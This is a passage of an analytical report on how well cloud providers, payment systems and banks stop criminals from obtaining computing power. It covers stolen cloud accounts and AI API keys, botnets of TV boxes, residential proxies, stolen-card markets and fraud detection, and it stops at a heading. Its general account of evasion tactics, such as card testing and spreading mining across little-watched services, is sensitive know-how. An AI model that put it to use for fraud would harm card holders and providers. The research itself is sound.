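In January 2024 Ukrainian police arrested a man suspected of taking over more than 1,500 accounts at a large American company's cloud service. SecurityWeek reports that the operation began in 2021 and that the provider reported it to Europol, the European Union's police agency, in January 2023. That was at least a year after the takeovers began and a year before the arrest.

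The suspect is believed to have mined more than $2 million in cryptocurrency, according to a Europol statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2024). The Ukrainian police said that he had created more than one million virtual computers (The Hacker News, 2024). That is about $2 of income per machine, so most of them must have been small or short-lived. If he earned as much per dollar of cloud computing as Parks did, the bills would have come to about $7 million, or a little under $5,000 per account.

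Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) examines how intruders got into a sample of its customers' systems in the second half of 2025. In 44.5% of cases, they exploited flaws in software that customers had installed, up from 2.9% in the first half of the year. The share involving weak or missing passwords and other credentials fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. Within about 48 hours of one serious flaw becoming public, attackers were using it to install cryptocurrency-mining software.

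Google suggests that its stronger default protections may have pushed attackers away from passwords. The figures don't settle this, because they are shares of all break-ins. The share due to passwords would also fall if attackers guessed as many passwords as before but exploited many more software flaws.

Quotas don't always limit the damage either, because a quota on the main server-rental product doesn't necessarily cap what an intruder can spend across the whole account. *AWS's Hidden Threat* (Brucato, 2024) describes a cryptocurrency-mining operation that avoided AWS's requirement to approve extra resources by spreading its work across services that attackers rarely use. The operation could cost a victim more than $10,000 a day.

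### Stolen keys to AI models

Programs usually connect to AI models with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer to bill. Anyone with the key can use the model at that customer's expense, without renting a server or passing a sign-up check.

In March 2026, thieves stole an access key from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do (METR 2026). A researcher had put an app on a personal server, and a flaw in the app silently turned off its login check, which let the thieves find the key. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of access to public models, or about $29,000 a day, twice Parks's daily average.

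METR says it didn't notice the surge sooner because its own experiments use models heavily, its staff were used to odd error messages, and its dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had hit usage limits. The AI company had also given METR free credits, so there was no bill to cause alarm, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key. METR says its own staff worked out that the surge was not part of an evaluation and then alerted the company.

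A customer's normal bill is not much protection either, because a thief can spend quickly. In February 2026 someone stole a key to Google's Gemini models from a team of three developers who usually paid $180 a month. VPNCentral's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days* reports charges of $82,314.44 in 48 hours. Unit 42 has handled cases in which resellers began using a stolen key within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. It explains that many AI companies don't cap usage because they don't want to interrupt their customers' work. Thieves who take over a developer's whole account can also remove spending limits and turn off alerts.

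A provider has less reason to catch theft early when it can charge the customer for the loss. Merrill got his money back, and the cloud companies lost what Parks never paid. But when a thief uses a customer's key, the charges go to the customer first. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that Google responded that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. The developers feared that even a third of the bill could bankrupt them. Unit 42 says that victims have very little chance of recovering such charges.

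Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports that some AI companies now detect account takeovers, log the affected users out and remove their stored cards.

In January 2025, Microsoft also went to court against a group of thieves it calls Storm-2139. According to *LLMjacking*, a post on a site for programmers, the group had made an industry of stealing access to AI services from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Microsoft (2025) says it disrupted the group, but the wider trade continued. The thefts from METR and the Gemini developers came a year later, and Microsoft (2026) still lists the theft of AI computing capacity among attackers' activities.

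### Are AI chips harder to steal than ordinary servers?

The figures from Google and Microsoft don't separate GPUs from ordinary servers, so the comparison rests on individual cases. GPUs seem better guarded against small, anonymous customers, given Google Cloud's limits on trial users and new accounts. PurpleUrchin's operators opened 130,000 accounts, but these gave them ordinary computing in many small amounts. A thousand trial accounts can't supply the powerful chips with fast links between them that a large AI model requires.

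The protection was weaker once a customer could talk to the provider. Prosecutors said that Parks repeatedly asked one company for machines with GPUs, then launched tens of thousands of them. He had a story about students, and Ho used the identity of a rich man in the technology business. Requiring large customers to go through a salesperson or a quota team gives someone the chance to ask questions, but that person may also want to win a big account.

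Fraudulent customers would have found it harder to talk their way out of paying in advance. Parks depended on credit, so a large deposit would probably have stopped him early. A deposit might have worked less well against Ho, who controlled a card with a high limit and whose victim's staff paid some of the bills. Even then, it would have limited the provider's loss to whatever the cardholder later disputed.

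Both frauds took place before the AI boom made GPUs so scarce, and providers may have become stricter since. The big thefts of 2026 involved access to models rather than GPUs, which may mean that the controls on GPUs work, or only that keys are easier to steal and resell. A thief with a stolen key can run only the models that the AI company offers, and only until the company or the customer cancels the key. To run their own model, thieves would still need access to GPUs.

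## How much computing power do hijacked machines supply?

People who steal cloud accounts or keys depend on a provider that may notice and cut them off. Hijacking other people's devices avoids that provider. The owners have already bought the machines, and they pay for the electricity and internet connection. A botnet is a set of hijacked devices controlled by one person or group. The controllers still need some servers and web domains of their own to send commands, and companies or police can seize those.

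Some botnets consist of home routers and cameras, and others of Windows computers. The largest recent ones consist mostly of cheap Android TV boxes, which people often buy to stream pirated television. Some of these boxes leave the factory with malware installed.

### What the devices can and cannot do

In late 2025, researchers at XLab, part of the Chinese security company Qianxin, took over a web domain used to control a botnet of TV boxes. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that 96.5% of the botnet's commands were to relay internet traffic for other people, and the rest were for denial-of-service attacks.

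Relaying traffic and flooding a target with it both take little processing. Relaying needs an internet address and some bandwidth. Flooding needs much more bandwidth, but many small devices can supply it together. In December 2025 the Kimwolf botnet took part in an attack of nearly 30 terabits a second. XLab estimates that Kimwolf had 1.8 million devices. If they had sent all the traffic, each would have sent about 17 megabits a second, which many home connections can manage.

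Memory is harder to combine across machines, and a large AI model needs a great deal of it. *Capacity over TFLOPS*, a 2026 study of medical language models on consumer computers, tested a fairly small model on two machines. The model had 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Neither machine's graphics card could hold it, so it ran on the main processor and took up 20 to 25 gigabytes of ordinary memory. One machine produced 2.36 tokens (pieces of words) a second and the other 0.62. At those speeds, a 500-word answer takes about five minutes on the first machine and 18 on the second. A cheap TV box has only a few gigabytes of memory and couldn't load the model.

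Slow connections make it hard to split a bigger model between homes. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) gives typical upload speeds of 5 to 10 megabytes a second. At those speeds, a home would need between half an hour and an hour to send one copy of that 27-billion-parameter model. According to the same paper, a laptop can often spare no more than 10 gigabytes of memory for training, and a device sits idle for about eight hours a day. Engineers have designed training methods for slow links, but one of the best known, DiLoCo, still requires every site to hold the whole model in GPU memory, as *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) notes.

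*On Harnessing Idle Compute* nevertheless argues that home devices are promising, because there are billions of them and together they offer as much computing as the cloud. In theory, about 37 of the fast laptops it describes match one H100, a common datacentre GPU. If each laptop works only eight hours a day, it takes about 110, so a million laptops would equal some 9,000 H100s. But the argument assumes modern devices with AI hardware, and software that can coordinate them despite their small memories and slow links. A botnet of TV boxes has much worse hardware, and its operator also has to keep the owners from noticing.

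### How many devices are there?

HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* describes a botnet of more than a million phones, tablets, TV boxes and other consumer devices, up from 74,000 in the original BADBOX. According to HUMAN Security, the FBI put the number in the millions in June 2025. In March 2026 American authorities seized the infrastructure of four botnets, including Kimwolf and its close relative Aisuru, which together had hijacked 3 million devices (CyberScoop, *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*). For Aisuru and Kimwolf alone, the internet company Akamai cites an estimate of 1 million to 4 million, which is too wide a range to show much more than that they were very large.

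The most recent case is XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes that Google and other companies dismantled in November 2026. Google blamed the manufacturer, Videostrong, for installing the malware. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the operation probably also cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other devices.

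Adding these figures would count many devices more than once. XLab found Aisuru and Kimwolf on the same boxes, and XCPE's boxes downloaded software from a company that investigators had linked to another botnet, Popa.

Individual counts can mislead too, because researchers usually see internet addresses rather than devices. Internet providers regularly give households new addresses, so one TV box can appear under several addresses over a few months. Böck, Levin and colleagues warn in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* that counting addresses can therefore lead to "drastic overestimates". In *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) tracked two botnets, Hajime and Mozi, for more than eight months and told the bots apart by the ID that each one uses within its botnet. These IDs are also imperfect, because two Mozi bots can have the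 same ID, and a Mozi bot takes a new one whenever its device restarts.

When researchers can identify infected machines only by IP address, a count for a single day is more reliable than a total over months. According to *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), which assessed a Dutch scheme for cleaning up infected machines, address changes start to distort counts only over periods longer than 24 hours. Daily counts can still be too low, because devices in the same home usually share an address and some networks put thousands of customers behind one.

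XLab saw 3.66 million Kimwolf addresses in total, but only 1.83 million on the busiest day. It estimates that the botnet had more than 1.8 million devices, because XLab controlled only one of the botnet's several domains and many boxes were switched off at any given time. That estimate seems reasonable, and it is about half the total number of addresses.

### What mining malware earns

Cryptocurrency mining gives a rough idea of what the processors in hijacked machines are worth. Most criminals who mine on these machines mine Monero, which ordinary processors can still mine and whose payments are hard to trace. Miners usually join a pool, which combines many people's computing power and divides the rewards.

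Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, used payments from mining pools to measure criminals' income. They started with 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, of which about 1.2 million were mining programs or their supporting files. They extracted the wallet addresses that received the programs' earnings and looked up how much the pools had paid those wallets. To avoid treating each wallet as a separate criminal, they grouped samples that shared a wallet, a download server or other infrastructure into a single campaign.

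Researchers found 2,235 criminal campaigns that had mined about 741,000 Monero, or 4.37% of the Monero in circulation. They valued these coins at $58 million, though nobody knows when the criminals sold them or at what price. The ten largest campaigns earned 60% of the total, and one earned 22%. Most were small, with 2,013 campaigns earning less than 100 Monero each, about $5,400 at the average price the researchers used.

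The true total was probably higher. One popular pool published no payment records, and the study could include only malware that security companies had already caught. It also left out mining by scripts on web pages.

The campaigns that earned the most tended to last longest. Eight of the 15 that mined more than 10,000 Monero ran for four years, while 63% of all campaigns lasted less than a year. Changes to Monero's mining algorithm, which forced miners to update their software, may have ended many campaigns. Only 28% were still active after the change in April 2018, and 3.5% after another in March 2019. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil suggest that such changes could work as a countermeasure. However, Monero's price also fell steeply in 2018, which gave criminals another reason to stop.

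More recent figures come from individual campaigns. Dahan (2025), in *Cryptominers’ Anatomy*, studied a campaign that had used thousands of machines since 2018 and earned $280,000, or about $47,000 a year. That is roughly one person's salary, though Dahan calls it extremely lucrative. Another campaign had more than 1,400 victims and had made $2,528 in total.

In early 2018, a botnet called Smominru was mining about 24 Monero a day, worth $8,500. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* counted more than 526,000 infected Windows machines, most of them probably servers. That works out to an average of 1.6 cents per machine per day, or about $6 a year.

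That estimate depends on the number of machines and even more on the price of Monero. If only half the machines were mining, each earned 3.2 cents a day. At the much lower average price that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used, each would have earned a quarter of a cent. Dahan's figures from 2025 give about 1.4 cents a day, which is close to the original estimate. That result combines the computing speed per victim in one campaign with the income per unit of speed in another, though the two campaigns mined different coins.

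At 1.6 cents a day each, about 50 hijacked machines would earn enough to rent the cheapest typical virtual server at MaxiDed, which cost $25 a month. Smominru's half a million machines together earned only about twice as much a day as Charles Parks did with fraudulent accounts at two cloud companies. The comparison is rough because the coins and dates differ, but it suggests a few large cloud accounts can supply as much useful computing as a huge botnet.

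### Renting out household connections

A hijacked device's internet address can be worth more to other criminals than its processor. A residential proxy service sends a customer's traffic through someone else's home connection, so the traffic appears to come from the household's address. Some householders agree to this. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) describes apps that offer a reward or a little money for sharing unused bandwidth. Others don't know it is happening, because the software came with a TV box, a digital picture frame or a pirated game (Whittaker, 2026, *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*).

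Owners of hijacked devices may never notice a difference. Researchers believe BADBOX 2.0's proxy network carried petabytes of traffic a day, according to HUMAN Security's *Unboxing BADBOX 2.0*. One petabyte a day spread over a million devices is a gigabyte each, less than many households use to watch a film.

Much of this trade takes place in the open, unlike bulletproof hosting. Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* reports that several security companies connected Popa to NetNut, a proxy service run by the publicly traded company Alarum Technologies. Two weeks later the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains. Google's report on XCPE named the programs that infected boxes downloaded, including software from a subsidiary of Oxylabs, a proxy company that investors reportedly value at $3.6 billion. That does not show that Oxylabs knew how its software got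 onto the boxes.

Home connections sell for little. XLab found that Kimwolf's operators had installed a program from ByteConnect, a company that pays app developers for their users' bandwidth. Its advertised rate is equivalent to $490 a month for 10,000 users, or about 5 cents each. XLab calculated that the operators could have earned $88,200 a month at that rate from 1.8 million devices, but nobody has measured what they received. The rate is less than a fifth of a cent per device per day, about a tenth of what Smominru earned by mining. The proxy companies resell the connections at their own prices, so the payment to the operator is only part of what a connection is worth.

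Residential proxies weaken any check that treats a home IP address as a sign of an honest customer. A cloud provider or shop may be suspicious of a visitor whose IP address belongs to a datacentre or to a different country from the billing address. A residential proxy lets a program on a rented server appear to be a home user in the right country. Krebs on Security lists account takeovers, advertising fraud and the mass copying of websites for AI projects among the common uses of these proxies.

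Blocking the addresses does not solve the problem, for much the same reason it failed against bulletproof hosts on legitimate networks. The household behind an address is usually a real customer, and the address may belong to somebody else next week. Blocking shared addresses does more damage. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) found that less than 2% of active IPv4 addresses carried over 40% of the traffic. Blocking one of those could shut out hundreds or thousands of people.

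There are also many addresses to block. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the figure in its title to the Digital Citizens Alliance, an American campaign group. That figure may overstate the number of homes, for the same reasons that address counts overstate the size of botnets, but even a tenth of it would give a proxy company two million American households to offer.

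### How long the supply lasts and how large it can get

A botnet can last for years even though its individual machines come and go. Popa had been running for four years when researchers connected it to NetNut, and Dahan's mining campaign for more than six. A Hajime infection, by contrast, lasts only until the device restarts, and the botnet then has to infect the device again. Smominru lost about a third of its machines in early 2018, when researchers took over some of its domains and a pool banned its wallet, but it carried on with the rest. Akamai reports that it infected 90,000 machines in August of a later year. When malware spreads by itself, its operator can replace lost machines for almost nothing.

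What a botnet does seems to affect its survival more than its size does. Popa had at least two million devices and did little except relay traffic. Kimwolf was about as large, but it also launched record-breaking attacks, and for a time its control domain ranked above Google in Cloudflare's list of the most popular domains. Its control domains were taken down at least three times, the authorities seized its infrastructure within months of its discovery, and Canadian police arrested its alleged operator in May 2026, as Krebs on Security reports. Two botnets can't establish a rule, but a quiet botnet can clearly grow to millions of devices.

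The size limit for mining botnets is lower because pools can see how many machines are working for each wallet. One pool bans a wallet for an hour if it has more than 1,000 machines, according to Dahan. On the criminal forums that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil studied, users recommended keeping a mining botnet below 2,000 machines. Some operators, including Smominru's, far exceeded that number. The largest campaign in the 2019 study moved to another pool after a ban, although its income fell.

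Whether hijacked machines can run a large AI model depends on how much memory each one has and how quickly it can exchange data with the others. Another million hijacked TV boxes would add a million IP addresses and a lot of bandwidth, but the model still couldn't run on them. The model's operator would need to get GPUs elsewhere, and could use the boxes to make the application for those GPUs appear to come from an ordinary household.

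## How well do payment systems stop purchases with stolen cards?

Anyone who applies for a server under a false name also needs a way to pay for it, such as a stolen card. Card-not-present fraud is the use of stolen card details without presenting the card, as in online shopping. Banks and regulators have counted it for years, so the figures for this chokepoint are better than those for hosting.

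### The checks on one purchase

Online shops usually ask for a card's security code, which the bank prints on the card but leaves off the magnetic stripe. A thief who copied the stripe at a petrol pump won't have the code, but one who took the details from a hacked online shop may. Shops can also send the billing address or postcode the buyer enters to the issuing bank, which checks it against its records.

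The payment processor then gives the purchase a risk score, an estimate based on past payments of how likely it is to be fraudulent. The processor may consider the amount, the buyer's location, how often someone has recently tried the card, and the device fingerprint (a set of browser and hardware traits). The issuing bank calculates its own score and also knows how the cardholder normally spends.

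If the payment looks doubtful, the bank can ask the cardholder to confirm it, for example with a one-time code sent by text message or through the bank's app. European law requires this kind of check, called strong customer authentication, for most electronic payments, but exempts some, including small ones and ones that a payment company rates as low risk. For an online purchase, the confirmation is valid only for the amount and seller that the cardholder approved.

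### Who pays when the checks fail?

If the purchase goes through without extra authentication and the cardholder disputes it, the shop normally loses both the $100 and the goods. If the bank authenticated the buyer, card network rules usually make the bank bear the loss. This gives shops a reason to ask for authentication, but the extra step makes some customers give up. In Europe, a payment company that uses an exemption from authentication becomes liable for any unauthorised payment, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*.

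In the United States, more of the cost of debit card fraud now falls on sellers. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, which covers debit cards from large banks, reports that sellers bore 65.1% of card-not-present losses in 2023. Across all types of debit card fraud, the banks' share of losses fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023, while cardholders' share rose from less than 2% to 21.8%.

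Much of the cost therefore falls on the party with the least information. The bank can see the cardholder's spending history and the shop can't, but the bank loses less when it approves a fraudulent payment. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) covers American debit payments through networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Between 2021 and 2023, sellers' card-not-present losses rose by 1.1 cents per $100 of spending, while the banks' losses fell by 0.1 cents. The Federal Reserve found that banks still spent more per payment on fraud prevention in 2023 than in 2011.

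In Europe, the customers of banks and payment companies bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, but their share ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. The EBA and ECB suggest that countries may interpret the same liability rules differently. British banks refund almost all victims of card fraud, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association.

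### The delay before a chargeback

A shop may not learn that a purchase was fraudulent until the chargeback arrives, which can take weeks or months. If a thief buys something on 1 March, the cardholder notices the charge on 31 March and the bank reverses the payment two weeks later, the thief has had six weeks to use the purchase. Visa and Mastercard generally allow about 120 days for fraud disputes.

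The delay also makes fraud harder to detect. A scoring model learns from past payments labelled as honest or fraudulent, but many frauds from the past few weeks still look honest because nobody has complained yet. Refused payments often get no reliable label, since no cardholder can dispute a purchase that never happened. Some chargebacks are also misleading because customers dispute purchases they made themselves (known as friendly fraud).

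Banks can sometimes find stolen cards before the thief uses them. If many defrauded customers shopped at the same place, the bank can infer that thieves stole the details there and replace the other cards used at that shop. In 2025, UK Finance passed 2.77 million compromised card numbers to the banks that issued them. But it warns that thieves can keep using data from a breach for months or years.

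### Why most refusals can be wrong

Even a good detector will refuse many honest customers, because there are so many more of them. Take 1,000,000 online purchases, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are fraudulent. A detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest purchases:

- It stops 900 frauds and misses 100.
- It also stops 4,995 of the 999,000 honest purchases.
- Of its 5,895 refusals, only 900, or about 15%, are right.

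The problem is the base rate, the share of all purchases that are fraudulent. The 0.1% in the example is realistic, since 0.068% of remote card payments in Europe were fraudulent in 2024.

Suppose each purchase is worth $100 and the goods cost the shop $80. By stopping 900 frauds, the shop saves $72,000 worth of goods. But it loses $20 of profit on each of the 4,995 honest sales it blocks, or $99,900 in all. The shop would make more money with no detector, unless it made up the difference by avoiding chargeback fees and penalties.

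A shop with these costs should refuse a purchase only if the chance of fraud is above 20%. If the goods cost only $20 to supply, the threshold rises to 80%, because a fraud costs the shop less and a lost sale costs it more. A hosting company with idle servers is closer to the second case, while one that is short of GPUs loses more to a fraudulent customer. Processors and sellers therefore deliberately let some fraud through. They can also ask for extra authentication when a purchase is doubtful, which lets an honest customer confirm the payment and carry on.

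### How much fraud gets through?

Official statistics usually compare the value of fraud with the value of all card spending. The table gives the loss per 100 units of local currency spent. Remote payments are those made online, by phone or by post.

| Place and year | All card payments | Remote card payments |
|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area (EEA), 2024 | 3.3 cents | 9.1 cents |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | 5.7p | – |
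| United States, large banks' debit cards, 2023 | 17.6 cents | about 20 cents |
| Australia, 2023 | – | 19.2 cents |

The EEA consists of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The American figure for remote payments is a rough estimate based on the Federal Reserve's finding that these payments account for 54.3% of fraud losses and almost half of spending. It is consistent with Hayashi's finding that the American rate was higher than Australia's. The American data exclude credit cards, so the comparison with other countries is inexact.

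These rates are low everywhere, but they are a poor measure of a thief's chance of success. They compare fraud with honest spending, so they would fall if honest customers bought more, even if thieves succeeded just as often. The pass rate is the share of attempted fraud that succeeds, and UK Finance publishes the figures needed to estimate it. In 2025, the industry prevented £1,333 million of card fraud and lost £595 million, so about 31% of attempted fraud by value succeeded, down from 39% in 2016.

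That estimate covers all card fraud, though remote purchases account for 71% of the losses. It also depends on how banks count the fraud they prevent. If a thief tries a card at three shops before it works at a fourth, banks might count three prevented frauds and one success, even though the thief got what they wanted. The pass rate for a persistent thief could therefore be higher than 31%.

British thieves now make less from each card but use many more cards. Between 2016 and 2025, the number of remote purchase fraud cases, each involving one card, rose from 1.44 million to 3.20 million, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. Total losses hardly changed, at £432 million in 2016 and £424 million in 2025. The controls seem to have lowered the maximum a thief can spend with one card, and thieves have made up for it by using more cards.

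### Does extra authentication work?

Remote card fraud costs about twice as much per unit of spending in the United States and Australia as in the EEA. One likely reason is that the European Union introduced strong customer authentication in 2020. In *Swiped* (2021), Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues noted that banks elsewhere were more likely than American ones to ask for a second proof of identity online.

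European data also suggest that strong authentication reduces fraud, and the EBA (2025) concludes that requiring it has helped. In 2024, the fraud rate for card payments inside the EEA was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. When the seller's bank or payment company was outside the EEA, where the law may not require authentication, the rate was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments. Overall, the fraud rate on payments to sellers outside the EEA was 17 times the rate on domestic payments.

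But authentication can't explain the whole gap. Even when cardholders authenticated their payments to sellers outside the EEA, the fraud rate was much higher than for payments inside it. Cross-border purchases may be riskier for other reasons, and thieves may look for foreign sellers that make fewer checks. Inside the EEA, however, the figures may understate the benefit of authentication, because many payments without it are ones that should be safe, such as contactless payments in shops.

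When companies relied on risk scoring in place of authentication, the payments they exempted as low risk were only slightly safer than average. In the second half of 2024, exempted remote card payments had a fraud rate of about 0.08% by value, compared with an average of 0.091% for all remote card payments that year.

UK Finance says criminals also commonly trick cardholders into revealing one-time codes, then use them to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet. The consumer group Which? argues that online security checks deterred card fraudsters only briefly. British cases of remote purchase fraud fell from 2.43 million in 2021 to 2.13 million in 2023, then rose by half over the next two years.

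UK Finance nevertheless credits authentication with reducing the average loss per case. Tricking a cardholder also takes more work per card than typing in a stolen number. The recent rise in cases suggests that the fraud is still profitable despite the extra work.

### What a stolen card costs

The best evidence on the supply of stolen cards comes from the leaked records of an online shop that sold them. Aliapoulios and colleagues analysed its sales from January 2015 to January 2019. The records matched pages that security companies had previously copied from the shop's website and test purchases that banks had paid for.

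The shop listed more than 19 million cards and took in $103.9 million before refunds. About 97% of its stock was magnetic stripe data, which thieves mostly use to make counterfeit cards for physical stores. It sold only 40% of this data, with prices starting at 21 cents. The other 448,000 cards came with the details needed to buy things online, and it sold about 83% of them.

Cards for online use were scarce. Their median price rose from $5.46 in 2015 to $14.55 in 2018, while the price of magnetic stripe data fell. Only 11 sellers supplied them, and one accounted for almost 60% of the revenue. The shop paid sellers an average commission of 81% for a batch of these cards, compared with 55% for magnetic stripe data.

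The shortage suggests that supply can limit this kind of fraud, but Aliapoulios and colleagues caution that it may have been specific to this shop or to the United States at the time. Thieves also have other sources. The shop sold about 374,000 online cards in four years, while British banks recorded more than eight times as many defrauded cards in 2025 alone.

Some of the cards no longer worked when the shop sold them. For 50 cents, a buyer could have the shop check a card and could get a refund if the bank declined it. The shop refunded 49,500 online cards, worth $597,000, or 12% of its revenue from online cards. However, 55% of the online cards it sold were non-refundable, and it refunded about 29% of the rest.

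If the other cards were dead equally often, a working card cost about $21 at the 2018 price. That figure may be too low, because some buyers probably didn't check their cards and the shop limited each buyer's refunds. The cost is still small compared with what a card can buy. A thief who turned cloud computing into cryptocurrency at the same rate as Charles Parks would recover the $21 by running up a cloud bill of only about $75.

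### Card testing and newer detection models

Card testing means making small payments to find out which stolen cards still work. The shop's checking service probably did this, and the shop also tested 20 cards from each new batch to estimate how many were good. The EBA and ECB suggest that criminals testing large volumes of card numbers may help explain why so little remote card fraud involves deceiving the cardholder.

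A single test is hard to spot because the sum is small and the payment may otherwise look normal, but a large number of tests is much easier to spot because it raises the base rate of fraud. Suppose that a small shop normally gets 1,000 honest payments a day, and a thief adds 1,000 tests. The detector from the earlier example would stop 900 tests and only five honest payments, so more than 99% of its refusals would be right. A processor that serves many shops can also notice when a thief spreads tests among them, a pattern that no single shop could see.

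The stolen-card shop seems to have become less able to test reliably whether its cards worked. It offered refunds on 96% of the online cards it added in 2015 but on only 17% of those it added in 2018, and its operators told customers that such cards were hard to check accurately. Banks and processors may have become better at blocking the tests. But the cards were also in short supply, so the shop may have found that it could sell them without offering refunds.

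There is less public evidence on the newer models that processors use. Adams (2026), in *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*, reports that Adyen, a Dutch payment processor, studied payments on its own system. Adyen says payment crime has declined overall but the threat is moving towards AI and abuse by customers, including friendly fraud, which is harder to spot. These are the company's own findings, and a fall in fraud doesn't show how many honest customers a model turned away.

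Any claim about a new model should include the share of honest purchases it wrongly flags. If the detector in the example still caught 90% of frauds but wrongly flagged only 0.05% of honest purchases instead of 0.5%, about 64% of the payments it refused would be fraudulent, up from 15%. The processor could then refuse more of the doubtful payments it now lets through.

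## How well do banks stop criminals from receiving and moving money?

Criminals who want to receive money need an account in somebody's name, whereas a thief who rents a server with a stolen card only has to get one payment approved. An online seller of counterfeit pills needs a merchant account to take card payments. A thief who breaks into bank accounts usually sends the money to a money mule, a person who receives it in their account and passes it on.

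### Three banks behind most spam

Around 2010, much spam email advertised pills, replica watches and pirated software. Organisations called affiliate programmes ran the websites that sold these goods, took the payments and shipped the orders. They paid independent spammers a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), tried to find which part of this business would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, and worked out who had registered the web domains, who hosted the sites and which programme ran each shop. They also placed more than 100 orders and got transaction details for 76 of them, which showed the bank that had collected the money for the seller.

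Only 13 banks had handled the 76 payments. When the researchers weighted the programmes by how much spam advertised them, three banks accounted for over 95% of the total, and one of these, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, accounted for over 60%. These are shares of spam rather than sales, so a programme with little spam but large sales would hardly count. The researchers also assumed that every shop in a programme used the same bank, but found only two exceptions among their purchases.

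Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domains. But there were about 900 other registrars, and a domain cost less than $1 in bulk. Servers were also easy to replace, since there were thousands of hosting companies and bulletproof hosting started at $30 a month.

Replacing a bank took much longer. The seller had to satisfy the bank, the card network and usually a payment processor, which took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues found no middleman specialising in risky customers who would provide a working account in less than five days. Few banks would knowingly accept such sellers. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study and saw many programmes change banks, but only one new bank appeared.

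One proposal was for American card-issuing banks to refuse certain payments to banks identified as handling payments for criminal sellers. A few test purchases would reveal any replacement bank, so the issuing banks could update their list faster than the sellers could open new accounts.

### What happened when brand owners complained

The card networks could already act against these sellers because their contracts with banks prohibit merchants from selling goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. When someone complains, the network warns the seller's bank, which may face a fine, according to Krebs on Security (2012). In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and raised its fines. That November, companies whose brands the sellers were copying began making targeted complaints, using test purchases to identify the accounts that received the payments.

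For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 25 pharmacy and 15 software programmes over two years, attempting 676 purchases and completing 429. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints. With few exceptions, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, while the seller could lose far more. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days as a reserve against chargebacks. A seller who takes $1 million a month would therefore have $300,000 to $600,000 tied up at the bank, and could lose it all if the account closed. McCoy and colleagues report that the sums at stake often exceeded $1 million.

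They then looked at what happened to the next purchase from a programme after one of its merchant accounts went out of use:

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
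| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints forced pharmacies to change banks but did not make them more likely to stop selling. Software sellers were twice as likely to stop after a complaint, though that result is based on six accounts out of 16. Some sellers who seemed to have stopped may instead have recognised the researchers and refused their orders. The comparison also leaves out the most direct effect of a complaint, which is to close an account. It covers only accounts that had already gone out of use, and many of those might have stayed open without a complaint.

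Persistence in complaining probably explains much of the difference. One software manufacturer complained about all the programmes, and complained again whenever they opened new accounts. Two programmes kept their accounts by dropping that manufacturer's products, which left it with no grounds to complain. A user of a Russian-language forum wrote that the trade was coming to an end and, a week later, mistakenly wrote that all the programmes had closed.

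The pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints covered less of it. A programme called PharmCash lost accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia, opened another at each, lost those too and then moved to two Chinese banks. The pressure still hurt, and one spammer wrote that Visa "is burning us with napalm".

Pharmacies increasingly hid what they were selling. In 2010 about 10% of their payments carried the wrong business category. The share rose to almost 50% over the last eight months of the study and almost 70% over the last two. Some programmes also began to screen their customers to keep investigators out, but this drove away real buyers. After one programme started asking for photo identification, a spammer who worked for it reported that only about 10% of orders went through. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes a later, more organised form of screening,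 in which payment companies share lists of suspected investigators. This makes each account harder to find and report.

Sellers who lost their card payments had few other ways to get paid. At one large online pharmacy, cards had brought in over 95% of revenue. Some programmes selling software tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead, by all accounts without success.

### Cutting off PayPal

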